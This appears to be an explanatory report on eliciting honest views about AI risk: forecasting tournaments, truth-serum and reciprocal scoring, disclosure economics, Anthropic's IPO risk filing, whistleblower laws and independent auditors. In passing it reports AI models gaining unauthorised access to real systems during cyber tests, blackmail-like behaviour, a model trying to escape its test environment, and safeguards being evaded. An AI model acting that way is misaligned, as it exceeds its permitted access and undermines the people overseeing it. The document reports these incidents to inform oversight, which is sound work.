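In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a tournament on threats to humanity for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups greatly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems achieved.

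| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecaster who said 2.3% got a Brier score of 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%. The four misses aren't independent, because faster general progress would have caused all of them. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

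The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including technical staff from frontier companies, and finds that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short" of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

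So far, events have fitted the lab leaders' views better than the experts'. In the late summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, and some of the doubters gave low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But in late 2025 the panel's median expert also predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33%, or five problems out of fifteen, shortly after the survey closed. By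 June 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

On the mathematics question, outsiders on the panel disagreed about how much weight to give an insider's public prediction. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half". LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that panelists with high forecasts often cited this remark as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. AI proved a different problem from the one he had in mind, about four months after his deadline, and the panelists who had dismissed his remark made worse forecasts.

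The panel's reports give medians and ranges for groups, so its members had little career reason to misstate their views. Like the sceptics surveyed in early 2025, they were probably sincere, and most of them lacked the evidence that company staff had. Scoring rules would have encouraged them to give the same answers, and people who relied on those answers would still have underestimated the pace of progress.

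### When nobody can mark the answer

Many of the most important questions have no answer that anyone scoring forecasts can look up, such as whether a lab's safety work has been adequate or whether an employee privately thinks the company plays down danger. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method for such questions, called the Bayesian truth serum. It relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, a tendency that Bayes' rule justifies.

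Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares. A separate score for the accuracy of the predictions gives people a reason to predict honestly too.

Suppose staff at a lab know that either 60% or 20% of them privately think the company understates risk, and consider the two equally likely. Someone who holds that view treats it as evidence for the 60% case and expects, on average, half of the staff to share it. Someone who doesn't hold the view expects a third of the staff to hold it. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

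| Answer | If 60% hold the view | If 20% hold the view |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it understates risk" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| "No, it doesn't" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An employee who holds the view thinks the 60% case is three times as likely as the other, so she expects to score 0.11 if she answers "yes" and −0.19 if she answers "no". A colleague who doesn't hold the view expects to score 0.05 for "no" and −0.28 for "yes". Both expect a higher score from answering truthfully, even though nobody checks whether the company understates anything.

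The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and expect one another to be honest. If everyone at a lab expects everyone else to give the official answer, the incentive to be honest can disappear. As with the Brier score, the reward must also outweigh whatever the employee fears, so the answers would still have to be confidential.

In the most relevant test, published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research misconduct. They told some of them that answers that scored as more truthful under the serum would bring a larger donation to a charity of their choice. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive, and 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6%. The difference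 was only about three percentage points for failing to report everything they had measured, which most respondents admitted even without the incentive. In other experiments, by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people claimed to recognise fewer made-up names when they were rewarded according to the serum. These results are encouraging, but few respondents can have worked through the formula, so some of the effect may come simply from telling people that lying will reduce the reward.

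Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organiser recruits two groups of good forecasters, keeps them apart and gives both the same question. Each person's reward depends on how close their answer is to the other group's median. Since they can't see that median, their best strategy is to predict what capable people would conclude after thinking hard, which usually requires thinking hard themselves. On questions whose outcomes could be checked, Karger and his co-authors found that people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the outcome.

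But reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for leaving out evidence that the other group lacks. The earlier researcher's test alarm justified raising the chance of danger from 10% to 31%. If the other group hasn't heard about the alarm, its median will be about 10%, so she will score best by answering 10% too. This gives her an incentive to repeat the consensus, as concern for her reputation would. Reciprocal scoring could work at an AI company only if both groups had seen the same internal results.

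LEAP uses a related method for broad questions about the pace of progress. It asks members to predict what share of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that progress since the survey has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

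### Why nobody can score extinction

Someone who forecasts the probability of human extinction will receive a score only if it doesn't happen. Their Brier score will then be *p*², where *p* is the probability they gave. Lower scores are better, so someone who cared only about the score would say 0% whatever they believed. Betting markets have the same problem, because a share that pays $1 after extinction is worthless to everyone. Its price would stay near zero even if all the traders thought extinction was likely.

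Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect after winning, but the other side can pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long predicted that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Anyone who could otherwise borrow at 3% above inflation should accept those terms only if they think the chance of AI ending the world by then is above about 27%. The bet is too small to reveal much about what Yudkowsky believes, though, and a larger one would need a lender who trusted the borrower to save enough for the repayment despite expecting the world to end first.

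For its questions on extinction, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for predicting each other's answers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts remained far apart despite these payments and months of discussion.

Forecasters can be tested on events that come sooner than extinction if they state in advance how those events would change their minds. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect that until after 2030, but the institute says AI systems had already reached the threshold in early 2025. Conditional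 forecasts like this make understatement harder, because an expert who has already given the higher figure can't easily go back to 0.3% once the condition is met.

Lab staff could make similar forecasts about whether a model will escape from a test environment, whether an outside evaluator will find that it sabotages its own safety tests, or whether an AI-run cyberattack will do a billion dollars of damage. The answers would be known within a few years, and the forecasters would still be alive to be scored.

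Such questions won't settle the argument about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so a listener couldn't decide whether to worry by picking out the best forecasters. In a 2024 study, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the other group's was 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

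### Betting on the employer's secrets

Public prediction markets already offer bets on AI companies' plans, and some insiders have evidently taken them. In early 2026 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company had fired an employee for using confidential information on markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED's report, says OpenAI did not name the person or give details of the trades. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The firm inferred this from signs such as new accounts placing large bets, so some of the bettors may just have been lucky.

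In May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using internal data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket from bets about the most-searched people of 2025. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Google put him on leave and called the use of its data to place bets "a serious breach of our policies". According to the complaint, he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets as Google's internal figures moved towards the singer D4vd. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They did not flatly deny that he had used internal information, but argued that the bets were ordinary gambling on a foreign platform and outside the reach of American commodities law (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

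If the complaint is accurate, the market worked as its designers hoped. Spagnuolo's bets closely followed his evidence, and anyone watching the price could have learned something true before Google announced it. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had courted people with inside information because their bets were supposed to be a useful "signal". Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to ban trading on confidential information. Outsiders lose a source of honest views, but the companies' objection to such bets is fair, since a bet can reveal a secret just as a leaked document can.

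None of the reported bets was a warning about safety. A researcher who had seen an alarming test result could bet that the company would delay a model, but she would risk prosecution as well as dismissal. An internal market with play money would avoid the risk of prosecution, but its prices would still be sensitive. If staff gave a product a 40% chance of causing harm, a plaintiff's lawyer could use that forecast against the company.

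People who can influence an outcome should not be betting on it either. Kalshi suspended Mark Moran, a candidate for the US Senate, after he traded on his own campaign. He sued for $15 million, and Kalshi has asked a federal court to dismiss the case (Curcio, 2026, *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*). An engineer at an AI company who paid $1,000 for 10,000 shares in "the launch will be late" would make $9,000 if it was late, and could probably delay it. Polymarket's new rules also bar people who can influence the result, but at a frontier lab such a rule would exclude many of the people who know most.

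Small stakes remove the temptation to cause a delay or an accident to win a bet, but the winnings are also too small to make up for harm to a career. A lab could instead let staff forecast confidentially, for modest rewards, on projects they don't work on, with someone outside the company keeping the scores. The staff would then be relying on second-hand evidence, and no frontier company has published results from such a scheme.

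## Do disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers bring out honest views?

A confidential forecasting scheme works only if the company agrees to run it and staff agree to take part. Governments don't need that consent to order a company to publish what it knows, penalize it for misleading statements and forbid it to punish staff who report a danger. According to a well-known economic argument, they may not need to order disclosure, because people will infer from a company's silence that it is hiding a bad result.

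### Why silence can amount to a confession

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose three AI companies have measured the chance that their models will cause an accident costing $100 million. The results are 2%, 12% and 16%, and each company can prove its own. An insurer knows the three figures but not which company has which, so it charges a company that stays silent $10 million, based on the average risk of 10%.

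The safest company proves that its risk is 2% and pays $2 million. The insurer now knows that any company still silent has a risk of 12% or 16%, so it raises the premium for silent companies to $14 million. The middle company preferred to stay silent when that premium was $10 million, but it can now save $2 million by proving that its risk is 12%. The insurer can then infer that the remaining company's risk is 16%. This works even if none of the companies values honesty, because each is only trying to lower its premium.

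### Why companies keep quiet anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose publishing a result costs $3 million, perhaps because rivals learn from it. The middle company would then pay $15 million in total, including its premium, if it proved that its risk was 12%. It would pay only $14 million if it stayed silent, so it doesn't publish, and the insurer can't tell it from the riskiest company.

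OpenAI's response to questions from Congress shows how hard such a silence is to interpret. In a letter to Sam Altman, Representative Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI had "failed to release the logs" of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). A company might withhold such logs because they are damning, but a company with little to hide might also withhold them because they could help future attackers.

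Ronald Dye identified a different obstacle in 1985. The audience may not know whether there was anything to disclose. Suppose six of twelve companies have never run the test. The other six have, and found risks of 2%, 12% and 16%, with two companies at each level. The two safest prove their results, which leaves the insurer with ten silent companies whose average risk is 11.6%. It charges them $11.6 million each, so the companies at 12% gain nothing by proving their results. The two riskiest pay $4.4 million less than they should because the insurer can't tell them from companies that never ran the test.

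A letter of 9 September from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator asked for a complete list. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether an AI company had no other incidents or hasn't mentioned them.

Audiences also tend to be too trusting. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no report didn't assume the worst, and those with bad results took advantage by staying silent.

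A law that makes companies publish any test results they have can backfire, because a company can avoid bad results by not running the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this point in 1985. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly addresses this problem by requiring the largest developers to write and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of the assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would harm security.

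### Facts can be compelled, but beliefs hardly can

Unravelling, in which companies disclose information because silence would look like bad news, depends on proof. A company can show an insurer a test log, and an inspector can check whether the log is complete, but nobody can check whether a researcher who writes "5%" believes 20%. If a regulator required every lab head to give a probability of catastrophe, they would probably give the consensus figure or write a paragraph about deep uncertainty.

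The US Supreme Court gives governments more room to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" than to make them express views. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech, partly because the requirement made them reveal opinions on contested subjects.

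The law can still punish an insincere opinion if there is evidence of what the speaker thought. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned opinions in the documents that companies file before selling shares, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But investors can sue if the company didn't hold the opinion, or made it misleading by leaving out facts about its basis. If Anthropic told investors that it believed the danger was small when it didn't believe this, the statement could be legally false even if no disaster ever happened.

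Evidence that a speaker privately held a different view usually has to come from something they wrote. Merrill Lynch's Henry Blodget privately called one company a "piece of junk" while his firm was publicly recommending its shares. New York's attorney general learned this by demanding his emails. Blodget later paid $4 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting wrongdoing.

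### What reform did to stock analysts

Since October 2000, America's Regulation Fair Disclosure has barred listed companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before making it public. Until then, an analyst who criticised a company risked losing its private tips. Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy found that these tips had been valuable. Before the rule, "buy" recommendations from analysts who had attended the same university as a company's senior managers earned investors 9.4 percentage points a year more than other analysts' recommendations. That advantage almost disappeared after the rule took effect.

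The rule made analysts less dependent on companies' goodwill but also less well informed. Anup Agrawal, Sahiba Chadha and Mark Chen found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate and disagreed more with one another. The internet bubble was bursting at the same time, which also made earnings harder to predict, so the rule may not be the only cause.

The second reform dealt with pay. In April 2003 ten investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that they had slanted research to win business. They also had to keep their bankers out of decisions about analysts' pay and coverage, and buy independent research for their clients. Other rules from that period required firms to publish what share of their ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell".

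Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach compared recommendations before and after these changes. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. Analysts were no longer more likely to rate a company highly if their bank did business with it, although they were still reluctant to rate such a company poorly. Recommendations overall became less informative, partly because analysts used neutral and negative ratings more freely. Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Mike Stegemoller later found that the bias in favour of clients had fallen substantially at the banks that signed the settlement but persisted at those that didn't.

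That difference between banks suggests that the settlement itself mattered, since the end of the boom affected all of them. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent would be to stop managers who depend on a product launch from deciding the pay or dismissal of staff who judge whether the product is safe. Most safety researchers would still hold shares in the company, and that conflict of interest would be harder to remove.

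### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

A much easier reform is to leave the conflict of interest in place and require advisers to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them suggestions.

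Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses by the people they advised. They suggested about $20 when they earned more for high guesses and the guessers didn't know it, and about $24 when the guessers were told about the conflict. The guessers then marked the advice down by $6 instead of $3, which wasn't enough to offset the extra $4. The advisers earned more with disclosure, and the guessers earned less.

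In later work, Cain and his co-authors argued that disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more because they expected listeners to discount what they said, and because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure worked better when listeners could punish bad advice, even at a cost to themselves. These experiments involved strangers and small sums, and a researcher with a reputation to protect may behave better. Still, a lab employee who opens a talk with "I own shares in this company" doesn't help the audience much, because listeners don't know how much to adjust for it, or even in which direction.

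### What Anthropic told investors

AI companies face heavy liability for their statements about risk only in share-offering documents. If a prospectus leaves out an important danger, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, and can recover up to the price they paid. Nobody can sue a company for giving too many warnings, so the obvious response is to list every risk.

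Anthropic's IPO filing discussed risks at record length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But length isn't a good measure of candour, because Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

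In the filing, Anthropic is most candid about things that have already happened. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people or models had got round them before.

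The beliefs of people at the company are much harder to find in the filing. The main sentence on extinction, which ABC News quotes, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". It doesn't specify who is concerned, how likely they think extinction is or when it might happen. It also limits the danger to AI developed without "appropriate safeguards". Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

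| Subject | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | The same people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Some people are concerned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose existential risks | Evan Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade. Dario Amodei: 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Control | Safeguards are incomplete, and the company may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are | Samuel Marks: researchers have no reliable way to align these systems |
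| The cost of safety | The company will accept outside evaluators by itself, but would slow down only if the whole industry did (Mowshowitz's reading) | Amodei, after the shares were sold: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones |

The last row is the most awkward for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei later announced a delay, which fits that reading, although he may have decided on it after the filing. But a company that is selling shares has a reason to sound less worried than its staff and less willing to give up profit for safety.

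Lawyers also seem to have recast dangers to the public as dangers to the business. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), Anthropic warned that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and become hard to detect or correct, and that its ability to offer useful AI models "could be adversely affected" as a result. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing presents the harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. Anthropic voluntarily publishes some information of this kind in a separate report, which evaluates how far its systems pose catastrophic risks and describes how it monitors them, though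 one appendix is blacked out.

Liability can also discourage frankness outside the prospectus. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports a similar warning that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". By putting both warnings in writing, Anthropic has told its own staff that blunt talk is a business risk.

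On the other hand, a company takes a bigger risk in publishing a bland prospectus when its staff speak bluntly in public. A commentary from The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, its head of alignment science would be on the public record contradicting it. Hubinger's post may be one reason Anthropic admits in the filing to concern "within our organization".

The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may have read the passages on extinction as boilerplate, or may already have known what they said.

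In this case, liability led to candid disclosure of incidents but only boilerplate about beliefs. Later filings could be more useful than the first because readers will be able to compare them. Cohen, Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that most American companies repeat last year's report with few changes, and that a company's shares tend to do badly after it rewrites the text, particularly the section on risks. If Anthropic later removes the words "within our organization" or adds a new kind of incident, outsiders may learn more from that edit than from the original 69,800 words.

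### What the whistleblower laws cover

Employees can disclose what their company leaves out if the law protects them for doing so. Four sets of rules matter most to those at frontier AI companies.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | What kind of concern | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
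| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | It has no whistleblower section. The state's general labour law covers employees, former employees and contractors | Law-breaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act covered since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | A reasonable suspicion that a company has broken or will break the act | The company and the authorities, then the public in some cases |
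| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, in committee since May 2025 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security lapses, law-breaking, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress and supervisors |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest companies must run an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about these risks and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

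That last rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. They point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff can see this.

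The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would extend whistleblower protection nationwide. Three senators from each party introduced it, and 22 groups wrote to the committee chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Office of Senator Grassley says restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from going to Congress. The bill hasn't had a vote. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action since its referral to committee thirteen months earlier, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen it. Another AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner, stalled around the end of September when a Republican objection blocked it, Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner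 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

### Is an opinion about risk protected?

Suppose three engineers at a California lab each have a worry. The first knows that the company skipped a test it had promised in its published safety plan. The second has seen a model try to escape its test environment and thinks the model is too dangerous to release. The third has no inside evidence but thinks the industry has a 20% chance of killing everyone.

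The first engineer is well protected, because a company that breaks its published plan violates SB 53, and California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of a statute. The second is probably protected if she works on safety and takes her concern to a manager or the attorney general, because her opinion that the model is dangerous concerns a specific danger and is supported by evidence. The third engineer's opinion is too general for SB 53 and would be too general for the federal bill, which also requires a "substantial and specific" danger.

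Legal protection depends as much on an employee's job and whom they tell as on the concern itself. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so SB 53's special protection might not have covered him even if he had taken his warning to the attorney general instead of posting it on X. None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who talks to a journalist or to a private non-profit such as METR, though dealings with outside safety groups were central to two of OpenAI's three dismissals in October 2026.

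European law gives whistleblowers more freedom to go public. They may do so if they report a breach and get no proper response within a set period, usually three months, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a reasonable suspicion that a company hasn't done so counts as a suspected breach. But these rights cover only people who work under EU countries' laws, and most staff at frontier AI companies work in California or London.

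An engineer whose worry is only an opinion may get more help from laws unrelated to AI. California has long barred employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and this protection might cover signing a statement that asks the government to slow AI down. Anthropic's listing also gives its staff federal protection if they report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud. An employee who thinks the company's leaders are more frightened than they admit in its filings could report that to the regulator. But it would be difficult to win a case by arguing that the leaders believed the risk was 25% and wrote only that "concerns have been raised".

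SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. No other American law comes closer to banning companies from understating risk. The rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as documents about the company's shares, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

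### Auditors with a desk at the company

Outside auditors could solve the problem Dye identified, because they could look through a company's records and tell the public whether there was anything to report. They could also ask staff in confidence what they think and publish the totals. On 12 September 2026 Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators what Korbak and colleagues call "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei promised the same for Anthropic.

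Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, objects that OpenAI decided whether, when and within what limits METR and Redwood Research could conduct their earlier review of the Hugging Face attack. Carson runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but two members of Congress had similar worries. Blumenthal asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI had restricted what the auditors could see.

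How auditors are paid can change what they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and dust, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a sample of readings checked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

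METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on companies for access and might soften a report to make sure it gets the next model. The system would be closer to the Gujarat reform if every frontier company had to pay into a central fund and someone other than the companies assigned the auditors.

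Auditors who get an employee's access may also have to sign an employee's confidentiality agreement, which could stop them from publishing anything they find. Companies can reasonably remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. But if they can also remove conclusions, readers can't tell whether the auditors found no problems or the company cut them from the report. One compromise would be to let the company redact facts but not the auditor's overall judgment, and to require the auditor to state how much was redacted.

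A voluntary promise also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. Carson wants a law that guarantees access for independent auditors, who would work alongside government examiners. A smaller step would be to adapt a rule from finance. When an American listed company dismisses its accountants, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with them, and the accountants must state publicly whether they agree with what the company said. Under a similar rule, AI companies could still shut an auditor out, but they would have to disclose it publicly.
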